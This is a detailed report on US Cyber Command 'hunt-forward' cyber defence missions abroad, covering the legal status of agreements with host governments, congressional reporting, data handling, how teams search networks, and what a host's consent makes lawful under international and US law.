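A binding international agreement creates legal obligations between the governments that make it. A non-binding instrument carries political or moral weight, but breaking it does not breach a treaty obligation. State Department lawyers decide whether an instrument is binding by looking at who the parties are, whether they meant to bind themselves, how significant the undertaking is and whether its terms are specific enough to enforce. The title doesn't determine its status, so a "memorandum of understanding" may be binding.

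Suppose a hunt-forward document provides that the visiting team "shall delete all copied files within 90 days". The wording is specific and mandatory, which suggests a binding agreement. If the document records only that the participants "intend to handle data responsibly", it probably isn't one. The vaguer version is quicker to agree, but it leaves the host with a much weaker complaint if the files turn up somewhere else two years later. (What the host's consent permits in law is a separate question, since a government can limit its consent without signing a treaty.)

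The choice also affects what the US Congress learns. Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 because presidents were making international commitments outside the treaty process, sometimes without legislators knowing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The original act required the executive to send Congress the text of such agreements within 60 days after they entered into force. Congress tightened the rules in 2022, and the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)* gives 19 September 2023 as the date the changes took effect.

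An agency that concludes a binding hunt-forward agreement now has 15 days to send the signed text to the State Department. Every month, the department must send new agreements to congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees, with an explanation of the legal authority for each. Classified text goes in a classified annex. But a document that only fills in the technical details of an existing agreement may not count as a separate one, so a broad agreement reported years ago could be the basis for several later missions.

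The State Department normally has to publish a binding agreement on its website within 120 days after it enters into force, but classified agreements and agreements about military operations are exempt. A hunt-forward agreement would very likely qualify on one or both grounds. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the department will still provide an unpublished agreement on request unless it is classified or otherwise legally protected from disclosure, so a military subject alone is not enough to keep the text secret.

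The rules are much looser for non-binding documents. Since 2023 the act has also covered some non-binding instruments, mainly those likely to have a significant effect on US foreign policy, but it excludes those made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. A non-binding hunt-forward arrangement signed by Cyber Command would almost certainly fall within that exclusion, so the State Department would not have to report or publish it.

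A senior legislator could not easily use the act to demand it either. The chair or senior opposition member of either foreign affairs committee can normally bring a non-binding document within the act by writing to the secretary of state. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to request the US arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States, and the administration later handed over the diplomatic notes. But the exclusion for military and intelligence documents applies to these requests too. The Congressional Research Service reports that some legal scholars think it may exempt a considerable number of documents.

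Officials must write down a binding oral agreement, and the Air Force lets them do this in a simple memorandum. The act has no similar explicit requirement for non-binding ones. If a team leader and a host official agree orally that the team may look at one more server, American law may not require anyone to record it.

The U.S. Code also requires the Pentagon to brief the congressional armed services and appropriations committees every quarter on its military cyber operations. These committees may therefore hear about a mission whose terms the foreign affairs committees never see. But a briefing is a weaker check than reading the terms, because legislators who haven't read them can't compare them with what the team did.

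It is not clear which form Cyber Command prefers, but the rules give it good reasons to choose a non-binding document, which is faster to conclude and doesn't have to go to Congress. A host that wants to keep the visit quiet has much the same reasons, but one that worries about spying has more reason to hesitate, since it may want firm written promises more than speed.

### What the terms have to cover

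The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University that collects declassified US documents, holds Cyber Command's press release on the Ukrainian mission and its explainer on hunt-forward operations. Cyber Command wrote both for the public, and neither sets out an agreement. US Freedom of Information Act requests can produce internal papers. In September 2018, Cyber Command gave the Archive a partly censored task order (U.S. Cyber Command, 2018) less than four months after the Archive requested it. A hunt-forward agreement would probably be harder to obtain, because it also contains a foreign government's information.

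The table lists the terms governments have to settle for a mission. "Confirmed" means officials or reporters have publicly described how missions handle the matter, although the exact wording is unknown. "Inferred" means the governments would need an answer but have not said what it is.

| Term | What the two sides must decide | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | Which networks the team may search | Confirmed | The host chooses them, according to U.S. Cyber Command |
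| Methods | What the team may connect and how it may search | Confirmed as a subject of the talks | The Record on the usual negotiations |
| Dates | When the team arrives and how long it stays | Inferred | Missions last weeks or months, but no agreed timetable is public |
| Data | What the team may copy, take home, share and keep | Confirmed for malware and indicators of compromise; inferred for everything else | Hartman told The Record that malware leaves with the partner's permission |
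| Remediation | Who removes intruders and fixes weaknesses | Confirmed | The host does, on American advice, according to Hartman |
| Publicity | Whether and when anyone may announce the visit | Confirmed | Cyber Command names a host only if the host agrees, according to Hartman |
| Legal status of personnel | Who may prosecute team members, and what customs and tax rules apply | Inferred | Status-of-forces agreements normally cover this, but no official has said which one applied to a mission |
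| Ending | Who may stop the mission, with how much notice, and what happens to equipment and data | Inferred | Cyber Command withdrew its team from Ukraine, but the terms for doing so are not public |

The most important gap is in the data row. Officials have explained what happens to malware, which the host is usually glad to share because it belongs to the intruder. They have said much less about the host's own network diagrams, user lists and copied records, which would be valuable to a spy. A government drafting its first invitation should put most of its effort into the terms for this material. It could require the team to return or destroy the material by a fixed date, and name the American agencies that may see it in the meantime.

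How a mission ends probably gets too little attention. A host may want the team to leave early because of a change of government or a leak to the press. The team may also leave before the host is ready. In either case, someone has to decide who disconnects the sensors and who takes over any open investigations.

### Why some hosts keep missions secret

The countries that host missions are often kept secret. By May 2022 the CNMF had carried out missions in 16 countries, but U.S. Cyber Command named only five when it gave that figure: Estonia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine. Haugh told the Senate that in 2023 the command had teams working simultaneously in every region covered by a US military command, SecurityWeek reported. GovCIO Media gave the location of the first Latin American mission only as US Southern Command's area, which covers 31 countries.

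Hartman said that six to ten teams might be abroad at any one time and that Cyber Command doesn't discuss missions still under way. This is partly because an intruder who learns that hunters have arrived can delete his tools, go quiet for a month or do as much damage as possible before they find him. In the European mission that followed the SolarWinds affair, Hartman said, the Russians never knew that the Americans were watching.

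Some hosts want a mission kept secret even after it ends. Announcing it reveals that the government suspected a break-in, and may show other intruders where to look for weaknesses. It can also annoy a powerful neighbour or start an argument at home about American soldiers reading government email. Illia Vitiuk, then head of the SBU's cyber division, gave a different reason for secrecy when he declined to explain how his staff had caught a later Russian attack. He did not want the adversary to learn what Ukraine could detect.

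Other hosts decide that the publicity is worth it. Latvia let the United States announce a mission on its networks, and U.S. Cyber Command's *Shared threats, shared understanding* (2023) describes that mission, in which Canada also took part. Ukraine waited before disclosing its mission. The CNMF published its account in November 2022, nine months after the team had left Kyiv, and the SBU gave its own account only in 2023. If a country at war can disclose a mission within a year, a host at peace needs a good reason to keep one secret permanently.

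Secrecy makes it hard for anyone outside the two governments to check whether the team kept to the terms. A legislator in the host country may not know that the mission took place, and a citizen whose letters to a ministry were on a searched server cannot complain that they were sent abroad. The Pentagon briefs American legislators quarterly, so in some cases a committee in Washington may know more about the search of a host's networks than the host's own parliament does.

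Keeping the agreements secret also weakens the next host's position. Cyber Command knows from its earlier missions which terms other governments accepted and which they disputed. A small country negotiating its first invitation has none of this experience and cannot look up the terms Lithuania or Latvia obtained. Cyber Command could fix much of this by publishing a model agreement that leaves out the names of hosts and networks. Intruders would learn very little from it beyond what Hartman has already said on a podcast.

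## What may the visiting team do on the host's networks?

A visiting team may connect its own equipment to the agreed networks, record their traffic, search for intruders and advise the host on how to remove them. The host removes the intruders itself. After the first mission to Croatia in 2022, Cyber Command stated that hunt-forward teams "do not mitigate threats on partner networks", according to Help Net Security's *U.S. Cyber Command deploys defensive operators to Croatia* (2022).

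### Connecting the hunt kit

The advance party takes home network diagrams that show where a ministry's network meets the internet, where its email servers are and which machines check passwords. Planners use them to decide where to put sensors, and they configure the equipment before the main team travels.

That equipment is the hunt kit, a set of portable computers and sensors. DefenseScoop's *DIU awards prototype deals for next-generation defensive kits for Cybercom* (2025) describes the newest type as a security operations centre in a box, meaning a portable version of the room where an organisation's defenders monitor its network. The team chooses components for each mission based on the size of the network and how many people can travel.

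Each of the US armed services used to equip its own teams, so the kits differed. Cyber Command's first standard model, the Joint Cyber Hunt Kit, reached its first four units around the end of March 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *First set of defensive cyber kits to be delivered to CYBERCOM units*. The manufacturer, a subsidiary of the defence company Parsons, planned to deliver 74 that year. Teams will use the same kit on the Pentagon's networks and foreign partners' networks.

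Mike Kushin, a Parsons executive, told Breaking Defense that teams have to travel to some networks and plug in on site because defenders can't watch every network remotely. Some military networks have no outside connection, and he said foreign partners' networks present the same difficulty.

A common way to do this is through a switch, the device that passes traffic between computers on a network. The host's administrator sets the switch to send the sensor a copy of everything that goes through it, while the original traffic continues. Officials have not said whether hunt-forward teams connect this way. One American operator in Kyiv told The Record only that the room had a big table with switches in the middle and "a mass of boxes and wires".

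Storage often limits how much the team can collect. Brad Hatcher of Sealing Technologies, the Parsons subsidiary, told DefenseScoop that teams try to capture all the traffic on a network, so they want as much disk space as they can carry. The sensor therefore copies the ministry's ordinary business along with anything the intruder does. Encryption will hide much of the content, but the records can still show which computers communicated, when and how much. A host that agrees to a search of one email network may be putting months of records of its officials' contacts on American disks.

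The team uses the first recordings to learn what is normal, which Hartman called getting a baseline. For example, a payroll server might send a large file to a bank on the 25th of every month, which could easily look like theft to a team that didn't know the transfer was routine.

### Working a case

The team first checks the network for malware and hostile addresses already listed in its kit, then looks at activity that doesn't fit the baseline. Hartman told The Record that such activity might be an attack, a badly configured machine or a careless user. The analysts meet at a whiteboard to choose the day's priority, then open an investigation and try to close it.

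He named host analysts, network analysts and malware analysts. ("Host" here means an individual computer, not the host state.) A host analyst examines what is running on a computer and who has logged in. A network analyst studies the traffic between computers, and a malware analyst takes suspicious files apart to see what they do.

Suppose a network analyst notices that a computer in a ministry's accounts office contacts the same unfamiliar address every four hours, even at night. A host analyst examines the computer and finds a program that is named like a printer driver and starts whenever the computer does. A malware analyst runs a copy on an isolated computer and sees it request instructions from the address. The network analyst can then search the recorded traffic for other computers that contacted the address, while the host analyst looks for the same file on other computers.

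A local colleague could save the visiting team work at several points, perhaps by confirming that the office bought an unusual printer. This is one reason for Americans and local staff to work on each case together. George Dubynski, the Ukrainian deputy minister who negotiated the Kyiv mission, told The Record that his side understood the Russians' mindset, language and tactics.

Examining a computer is more intrusive than copying its traffic. It usually requires administrator rights, which often also allow a person to change or delete files. It isn't public whether the Americans receive these rights or sit beside a local colleague who has them. A host should decide this before the team arrives, because it determines whether the visitors can alter the network.

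The team takes malware and other indicators of compromise out of the country with the host's permission. Hartman said the team can also send back "the data" for forensic analysis, working with the partner, but did not say whether each transfer needs separate approval. That data could include much more than malware, since a malicious program may be a single small file, while a full forensic copy of an official's disk contains everything the official has saved.

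### Why the host removes the intruder

According to Hartman, "the partner will take the remediation actions on their own network", but the hunt kit doesn't enforce this. Kushin told Breaking Defense that the kit "offers ways to do remediation" but that the teams are mainly responsible for that work. The limits on the team abroad therefore come from the agreement and whatever access rights the host grants.

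The legal reason for the arrangement is that a government may consent to a foreign team reading its traffic without consenting to the team changing its servers. A ministry's own administrator already has the authority to delete a file from its server, but if an American sergeant deletes it, a foreign military has altered another state's system, and the host must have agreed to that as well. The arrangement also makes it easier to establish responsibility if something breaks. If a deletion stops pension payments for a week, the host's officials will have made the change, although the Americans might have to answer for bad advice.

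There are also good technical reasons. The host's administrators know which systems depend on one another. A visitor who has been there for three weeks may not know that the door locks depend on an old account that looks suspicious. The administrators also need to know what changed, because they will still be there after the team leaves.

Removing only some of an intruder's malware may not keep the intruder out. CISA (2021), the US civilian agency for network defence, worked with the CNMF to analyse malware linked to the SolarWinds affair. CISA described a webshell (a small program on a web server that lets an outsider send the server commands) on a network that also had an active infection with malware called SUNSHUTTLE. It warned that the webshell could provide another way in even if the victim had removed SUNSHUTTLE.

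A host that deletes the first malicious file it finds may therefore alert the intruder without removing its access. In *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, CISA told victims of the same campaign to keep their remediation secret while planning it and carrying it out. It is usually safer to find as many of the intruder's ways in as possible and close them at the same time.

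Remediation is harder to organise when the host carries it out. The visitors may know the intruder best, but they have to wait for local staff, who may be few and busy. If the local staff haven't finished when the team leaves, the host still has known security gaps and fewer people to monitor them.

Accounts of the Ukrainian mission are less clear about the division of labour. The Record reported that a team of American and Ukrainian operators had "secretly removed" dozens of pieces of Russian malware, and the Cyber National Mission Force wrote that its team "conducted network defense activities aligned to critical networks". Both accounts could describe a mission in which Ukrainians made every change on American advice, or one in which Americans made some of the changes themselves with Ukrainian approval.

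### The European mission after SolarWinds

The European mission that Hartman described to The Record followed almost the whole procedure. In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, used updates to SolarWinds' Orion network management software to break into customers' networks. Cyber Command had practised on its copy of a compromised server before a European government asked for help.

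Analysts can make mistakes safely on a copied server. They can run the malware, record which files it creates and which addresses it contacts, and test whether their sensors detect it. They can repeat this until everyone on the team recognises the traces. On a live network, those traces would be hard to find among the ordinary traffic of thousands of users, and a clumsy search might alert the Russians.

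The team's sensors were still running after the host had evicted the Russians on American advice, so the team saw them try to return and fail. If it had seen nothing, it would have been unclear whether the Russians had gone or were still hiding inside the network. The failed attempt shows that the host closed at least one way in. It also suggests that the Russians had no other, since with another way in they would have had less reason to try, although a careful intruder might test an old entrance while keeping a second one in reserve.

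It is unclear how Hartman knew that the Russians had not noticed the Americans. The Russians' behaviour may have suggested it, or Cyber Command may have had intelligence about it. The Russians presumably realised that somebody had shut them out, but may not have known who had helped.

In April 2021, Cyber Command and CISA published eight SolarWinds-related files from hunts for the same intruders. According to U.S. Cyber Command, the CNMF and CISA had found the files on victims' networks during hunts that the victims requested. The files included variants of three malicious programs, GoldMax, GoldFinder and Sibot, and a new version of a known webshell. The intruders had used all four together. A joint malware report from CISA and the CNMF covered eighteen files and recommended responses.

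Neither Cyber Command nor Hartman has said that these files came from the European mission, although Cyber Command later called their source a hunt-forward operation. Hartman credited Homeland Security with helping to obtain the copied server, before the European request arrived. He and a CISA official presented SolarWinds as one of several case studies at a San Francisco conference in April 2023, but the summary from CISA (2023) does not mention a European host.

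No European government appears to have given its own account. The malware files show that the hunters found real SVR tools somewhere, but the story of the eviction and the failed return depends on Hartman's word.

### Support after the team leaves

Cyber Command can continue to help a host from the United States. The Cyber National Mission Force wrote that it gave Ukraine remote analysis and advice in addition to the hunt on the ground. In his 2023 interview, Hartman said he thought the two sides had shared more than 6,000 indicators of compromise. Some came from private companies and some from what the Ukrainians saw on their own networks.

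Help requires very little trust when the Americans send a list of addresses and file fingerprints and the host's staff do the searching. If the staff find a strange file, they can choose whether to send it to the Americans for analysis. The Americans don't need access to the network or have to work in a city that may come under attack.

If the team left behind sensors that reported to Fort Meade, American analysts could watch the host's traffic for months with no local colleague beside them, and the host might find it hard to say when the mission had ended. No official has said that a hunt-forward team has done this. The CNMF attributed its remote support in Ukraine to "new and innovative techniques", a phrase too vague to show what access it had.

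A host can decide which equipment and accounts will remain active after the mission's last day, and check that everything else is off. It also needs staff who can use what the Americans send, because a list of 6,000 indicators is of little help to a ministry with nobody to search for them.

### AI tools

Cyber Command uses artificial intelligence to analyse networks, but the evidence that hunt-forward teams do so is thin. CyberScoop reported that Morgan Adamski, the command's executive director, said AI had cut some analysis of traffic and computer code from days or weeks to "minutes and hours", but she was speaking about cybersecurity work in general. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), Reid Novotny, now the command's first AI officer, described trials of commercial models, with systems that let operators switch between them. Rudd told the Senate that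 the CNMF has its own AI task force and that many of the command's pilot projects already affect operations, but he did not connect them with work on partners' networks.

Kushin told Breaking Defense that the new hunt kit includes AI features to help identify and analyse threats, and that teams will take it on hunt-forward missions. This is the manufacturer's own description, given just as the first units were receiving the kit, so it is not evidence of how well the features work on a foreign ministry's networks.

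The US Army has gone further on American military networks. In August 2026 DefenseScoop reported that the Army was building AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, for jobs including host analyst. Seventeen units in its cyber command were already using such agents to search the Pentagon's network every day. The US Army's *Forging the Future* reports that a prototype of a separate monitoring system detected malicious activity with an 87 per cent success rate. That figure is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, since even a tiny rate would overwhelm analysts on a network that records millions of events a day.

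The Pentagon can give an AI agent access to its own network without asking another government. On a partner's network, the host would need to know whether the agent's model runs inside the kit or sends data to a company's servers, outside the host's control. The host would also need to know whether the agent can change anything, because a rule that the host carries out all remediation is of little use if the visitors' software can delete a file before anyone has discussed it.

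Faster analysis could still help hosts. If a team can analyse a day's traffic in an hour, it can search more networks during the same visit. The host's administrators would then receive more findings, and might not be able to check and fix them as fast as the team reports them.

### What a host could check for itself

Most of the limits on these missions are known only from American officials' descriptions. A host can check them mainly by keeping its own logs, putting its staff in the room and inspecting the equipment. Public evidence shows hosts using only one of these three methods.

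| Limit that officials describe | How the host could check it | Public evidence of the check |
|---|---|---|
| The team searches networks that the host has chosen | Record every machine that the kit contacts | None |
| The team installs unclassified equipment by agreement | Inspect the hardware and software before connecting them | None |
| The host makes the changes | Keep local staff present and review records of changes | Joint presence in several countries, but no known review of records |
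| Malware and indicators leave with permission | Log each copy and examine the disks before departure | Ukrainian approval for exporting malware, but no known examination of disks |

Accounts of several missions describe the visiting team working alongside the host's own staff. U.S. European Command's *Partnership in Action* described Americans working beside experts from Croatia's security and intelligence agency. U.S. Cyber Command used similar language about Lithuania, and its *CNMF deploys first defensive cyber team to Zambia* (2024) described a deployment of about three months alongside local network defenders. These accounts are American, but Dubynski also called the Kyiv mission a partnership.

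Under joint presence, a colleague sitting beside an analyst can see the screen, but not everything the kit writes to its disks. To cover some of that gap, the host could log the kit's connections on a separate machine that the visitors can't alter, then compare the log with the list of agreed networks. This would cost little, and it would show if the kit had contacted the tax office's server when the host had agreed only to a search of the foreign ministry. If the kit sent encrypted data out of the building, the log would show how much data was sent, but not what it contained.

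Inspecting the kit would be harder. Secrecy rules are less of an obstacle because the equipment is unclassified, but the host would need specialists who can tell a legitimate hunting tool from a hidden one. Cyber Command might also object, since some of the signatures on the kit come from the NSA and private companies. More simply, the host could supply the disks and keep them when the team goes home. It could then approve each file the Americans want to copy and would not have to rely on a promise to delete the rest.

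Hosts may already do some of this. A government that reviewed its logs and found nothing wrong would have little reason to announce it, and one that found a breach might prefer to complain in private. DefenseScoop's *Cyber Command awards nearly $60M contract for ‘hunt forward’ operations* reported that teams must build trust with partners before placing sensors on the partners' networks, but not whether any partner had also asked for technical proof. People outside the two governments can check even less. They can confirm that the malware Cyber Command publishes is harmful, but they can't tell from it which other files the team copied.

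## What does the host's consent make lawful, and what does it leave unlawful?

A foreign military team that entered a ministry and copied its network traffic without permission would break international law. If the host state consents, the same act is lawful between the two governments, as long as the team stays within the terms of that consent. But the host can't waive another country's rights, and its consent doesn't release it from its duties to its own citizens.

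### The rule on consent

Article 20 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* is the standard statement of the rule on consent. The commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished the articles in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them heavily. Under Article 20, if a state gives "valid consent" to a particular act by another state, the act does not wrong the state that consented, provided it stays "within the limits of that consent".

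The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017) applies the same rule to cyber operations. NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia launched the project, but the manual represents the views of the international lawyers who wrote it, not NATO's. Rule 4 prohibits states from conducting cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. Rule 19 lists consent among the circumstances that prevent an operation from being wrongful.

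Consent is valid only if the state gives it freely, through someone authorised to give it. A United Nations record of the commission's debate on an early draft shows that one member, Mr Pinto, wanted the article to require explicit consent, "freely and lawfully given", but accepted the word "valid", which is in the final text. The commission wrote in its commentary that a state must actually express its consent. A visiting team therefore can't assume it has permission just because the host would have agreed if asked.

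The effect of consent is less clear when the official who gives it has no power to do so under the host's own law. It depends partly on whether the sending state knew, or should have known, that the official lacked this power. Under Ukraine's constitution, for example, parliament must approve the admission of foreign military units. Whether a few dozen specialists in civilian clothes count as a unit is debatable, and neither government has said how it dealt with the question.

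The Democratic Republic of the Congo at first let Ugandan troops act against rebels near the border. In 2005 the International Court of Justice found that this permission was limited in place and purpose, and that Congo could withdraw it without any particular formality. A hunt team is very different from an occupying army, but a host could use the same reasoning to end a visit early, or to object if the team searched a network outside the agreement.

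The host must also give permission before or during the act. If it approves a search a week later, it may give up its right to complain, but the search was still unauthorised when the team carried it out.

### Is sovereignty a rule in cyberspace?

Consent makes a legal difference only if the act would be unlawful without it, and governments disagree about which cyber operations would be. They generally accept that international law applies online. But UN talks on how it applies failed in 2017, and a related process ended in March 2021 without agreement on that question, according to Goldsmith and Loomis in *"Defend Forward" and Sovereignty*.

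The main dispute is whether sovereignty is a binding rule that a state can break, or a general principle behind narrower rules. *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* describes a strong form of the binding-rule view, under which one state may do virtually nothing in another's territory that violates the other's domestic law, "absent consent". Most countries make unauthorised access to a computer a crime, so this view would rule out much government hacking done without consent.

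The British government rejected this view in a May 2018 speech by the attorney general, Jeremy Wright. He accepted that sovereignty is a fundamental principle, but he did not think it created a specific ban on cyber activity beyond the existing ban on intervention. C4ISRNET's *What is sovereignty in cyberspace* (2019) makes the speech sound more permissive than it was, because it reports that he thought no cyber operation, however hostile, violates sovereignty.

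Prohibited intervention means coercing another state over something it is entitled to decide for itself, such as how it runs its elections. By 2022 Britain had also named healthcare, financial markets and energy supply as areas the ban protects, according to a 2023 Department of Defense speech, *DOD General Counsel Remarks at U.S. Cyber Command Legal Conference*. A British lawyer could therefore call an attack on a hospital unlawful without relying on sovereignty as a separate rule. Secretly copying a ministry's email would be harder to bring under the ban, because copying doesn't obviously force the ministry to do anything.

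France took the opposite view in September 2019, holding that remote operations that cause effects on its territory violate its sovereignty. The African Union's common position goes further and treats spying on data stored on a state's territory as a violation of that state's sovereignty even if it does no damage. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts would require more than a trivial harmful effect to find a violation.

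The US position is closer to Britain's. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, set it out in a March 2020 speech, reproduced in CCDCOE's *National position of the United States of America (2020)*. He said existing international law, including the law on state responsibility, applies to what states do in cyberspace. But he did not think states had behaved consistently enough to create a general ban on non-consensual cyber operations that fall short of intervention or force. Just Security noted that this departed from an emerging consensus. His successor said in the 2023 speech that states must "take into account" one another's sovereignty, which leaves the question open.

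| View | When does an uninvited remote operation violate sovereignty? | What does the host's consent do? |
|---|---|---|
| African Union | When it targets data on a server in the state's territory, even without damage | Makes the copying lawful, within the agreed limits |
| Most Tallinn Manual experts | When it has more than trivial harmful effects | Makes agreed effects lawful, as well as the visit itself |
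| France | When it causes effects on French territory | Makes the agreed effects lawful |
| United Kingdom | Never by itself; it must break another rule, such as the ban on intervention | Permits the visit and rules out the coercion that intervention requires |

The dispute matters less for hunt-forward operations than for remote hacking, because the team travels to the host's territory. Britain's argument was about cyber activity and does not justify soldiers setting up equipment in another country's capital without permission. The team therefore needs an invitation whichever view the host takes. Under the American reading, consent also takes the mission outside the ban on intervention, since the Pentagon's general counsel described acts to which a state voluntarily consents as "inherently, not coercive".

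The disagreement matters again once the team has left. Suppose Cyber Command kept an account on a Zambian government network after a mission and used it to copy files the agreement didn't cover. In the African Union's view, this would violate Zambia's sovereignty even if it caused no damage. An American lawyer following Ney might see no violation of international law, apart from any breach of the agreement. A host can avoid that argument by including a clear ban on later access in a binding document.

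### Reading traffic and following an intruder

Suppose a government asks an American team to search its foreign ministry's email network for 60 days. The agreement lets the team connect sensors, read traffic and take malware back to the United States.

Reading traffic on that network is within the invitation, so the host cannot complain that the Americans wronged it, but its own citizens and officials may still have a complaint. Many constitutions protect the secrecy of correspondence, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. If the ministry needs a statute or a court order to monitor its employees' messages, it still needs one when Americans do the monitoring. The host should settle this before the sensors are installed, because the government will be the easiest party for an employee to sue.

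A few weeks later, the team sees the intruder use a stolen password to connect from the foreign ministry to the interior ministry. The record of that connection is on the foreign ministry's network, so the team may read it. The invitation doesn't allow the team to log in to the interior ministry's network and continue the search there, even if the same password would work and the host wants the intruder caught.

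The team can tell the host what it has seen and ask it to extend its consent, or the interior ministry's own staff can search for the intruder. Either may take a few hours, during which the intruder is active. The agreement could avoid this delay by naming an official who can approve a new network by phone, or by giving permission in advance for any government network that the intruder reaches. Advance permission lets the team act faster but leaves the host with less control, so a host that distrusts the team should probably choose approval by phone.

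Entering the interior ministry's network without approval would exceed the host's consent and might breach the agreement. It could also be a crime under the host's computer-misuse law, although a status-of-forces agreement might determine which country could prosecute. None of this would make the earlier search of the foreign ministry's network unlawful.

### Taking personal data home

Permission to export malware does not cover citizens' personal data. A full copy of a ministry's disk may include passport applications, complaints from citizens and payroll records. If the agreement allows the team to take only malware and other indicators of compromise, taking anything else exceeds the host's consent.

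A host government can consent to the transfer of data from its networks, but it can't give up its citizens' rights for them. Lithuania, Croatia, Montenegro and Ukraine are all parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence. In 2021, in a case about British mass surveillance, the European Court of Human Rights held that a state may pass intercepted material to foreign partners only if its own law sets out the circumstances and the state makes sure the recipient has safeguards against abuse. A hunt on one ministry's network differs from mass interception, but a citizen whose correspondence was sent to the United States would have good reason to cite the case.

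Privacy law may apply as well. In European Union countries, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts sending personal data outside the Union, but it exempts national security activities. A government hunting for Russian spies in its foreign ministry could probably rely on the exemption. Its case for the exemption would be weaker if the team had gone to a health ministry mainly to find badly configured servers.

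American law gives the host's citizens much less protection. The Pentagon's general counsel said in 2023 that the department's cyber operations comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. But in 1990 the US Supreme Court held that the amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen whose homes in Mexico American agents had searched with the approval of Mexican officials. The United States has also long maintained that its duties under the UN covenant apply only within its own territory.

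The data may also go further than the host expects. Congress ordered the Pentagon to write a framework for hunt-forward operations that sets out the roles of both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA) in analysing "relevant mission data", according to the U.S. Code. The NSA might need only the malware, but a host that wants to keep its citizens' records from an intelligence agency should remove them before any data leaves its premises.

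### Disabling a server in a third country

If malware in the host's foreign ministry reports to a rented server in another country, the host may ask the Americans to shut the server down. The host's consent cannot make that lawful, however clearly it is written, because under Article 20 consent affects only the rights of the state that gives it. The host cannot authorise an attack on a machine in the Netherlands, for example, any more than it could authorise a police raid there.

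Whether the shutdown would wrong the Netherlands depends on which view of sovereignty is correct. Disabling a server clearly has an effect, so it would violate Dutch sovereignty on the French view and probably on the view of most Tallinn Manual experts. On the British view it would be unlawful only if it broke some other rule, such as the ban on coercive intervention, and switching off one criminal's rented server would rarely coerce the Dutch government. In *Defend Forward & Sovereignty*, Taichman argued that the American defend-forward strategy upholds international law, but acknowledged that it was unclear whether its operations violate the sovereignty of third countries.

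The Americans could instead try to justify their action as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a wronged state may sometimes take to make the wrongdoer stop. If Russian intelligence rented the server, this might excuse a breach of Russia's rights, but not of the Netherlands' rights. It is also disputed whether the United States may take countermeasures on behalf of a host that is the real victim. Necessity, another possible excuse, requires a grave and imminent danger, and few intrusions into an email network would meet that test.

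The simplest lawful course is to ask the Netherlands. Dutch police could seize the server, or the government could consent to an American operation against it. Either could take longer than an intruder needs to rent a new server, but attacking the server would in any case be outside the hunt-forward mission.

### What American law authorises

International law determines what the United States owes the host, while American law determines who in Washington may send the team. The main statute is section 394 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, in which Congress directs the secretary of defense to prepare for military cyber operations and to conduct them "when appropriately authorized to do so". The original 2015 version covered operations in response to malicious cyber activity against the United States or its people. In August 2018 Congress added the defence of allies and affirmed that the military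 may operate in cyberspace where no hostilities are taking place, as in most hunt-forward missions.

Congress did not define "allies" in that section. Neither Ukraine nor Zambia has a mutual defence treaty with the United States, yet both have hosted missions. The lack of a treaty is probably not a serious obstacle, since the Pentagon can argue that a hunt in either country helps defend the United States by exposing an adversary's methods.

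A second provision of the 2018 legislation allows the president or defence secretary to authorise Cyber Command to disrupt cyberattacks in foreign cyberspace. It applies when Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting "an active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of such attacks against the American government or people. A team that only searches a willing host's network has little need of this power. It would be more relevant to the server in the Netherlands, but Congress cannot consent on the Netherlands' behalf.

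*The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations* (Chesney, 2020) argues that the president may also order cyber operations under his constitutional powers, without a specific statute. Executive branch lawyers think the president needs Congress's approval only for operations that amount to war, which they judge largely by the danger to American troops. The paper concludes that cyber operations on their own would rarely amount to war. This reasoning fits a remote operation better than a hunt-forward mission, whose team works in the host country. The team in Kyiv, for example, worked in a city that Russia was about to attack.

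None of this identifies the "unique hunt forward authority" that Hartman mentioned to The Record in 2023. He said it allows his force to deploy teams for defensive hunts, but he did not say who granted it or in what document.

Section 394 is unlikely to be the only legal basis for hunt-forward missions, because Congress wrote that nothing in it authorises specific operations. The 2021 provision on these missions requires the Pentagon to write a framework for them but gives no power to carry them out.

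Another possible source of authority is National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, a classified order from 2018. Lawfare described it as part of the executive branch's internal rules on when commanders may use cyber capabilities without asking the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) quotes a description of it as delegating authority for "cyber effects operations". A hunt team is meant to observe an intruder and leave any cyber effects to the host, so it may not need that delegation.

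The Cipher Brief's *Tracking U.S. Engagement in Undeclared Warfare* reports that General Nakasone thanked a congressional committee for the authority it gave his command in 2018 to operate "outside our networks", and then cited the previous year's hunt-forward missions. According to AFCEA's *U.S Cyber Command's Evolution Is Underwritten by Legal Authorities*, he said in 2023 that his lawyers had spent much of 2020 working out what the presidential memorandum meant for the command. He did not name a separate hunt-forward authority on either occasion.

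The authority therefore does not appear to be public, at least under that name. Weak evidence suggests that it is an unpublished order from the president or defence secretary, based on section 394 and the president's own powers.

None of these provisions makes the host's consent a condition of an operation. In 2023 Congress authorised cyber operations against Mexican criminal organisations "in consultation with the Government of Mexico as appropriate", which is much weaker than requiring Mexico's consent. International law and Cyber Command's own definition of these missions require the invitation. A host that wants firm limits has to put them in its agreement, because it can't count on an American statute to set them.

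### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Secrecy alone does not make a mission covert action, which requires the president's written approval. Covert action aims to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American role, and its legal definition excludes traditional military activities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*. In 2018 Congress placed clandestine military cyber operations in that excluded category. A secret hunt can therefore stay under the Pentagon's control, with less White House scrutiny than a comparable CIA operation.

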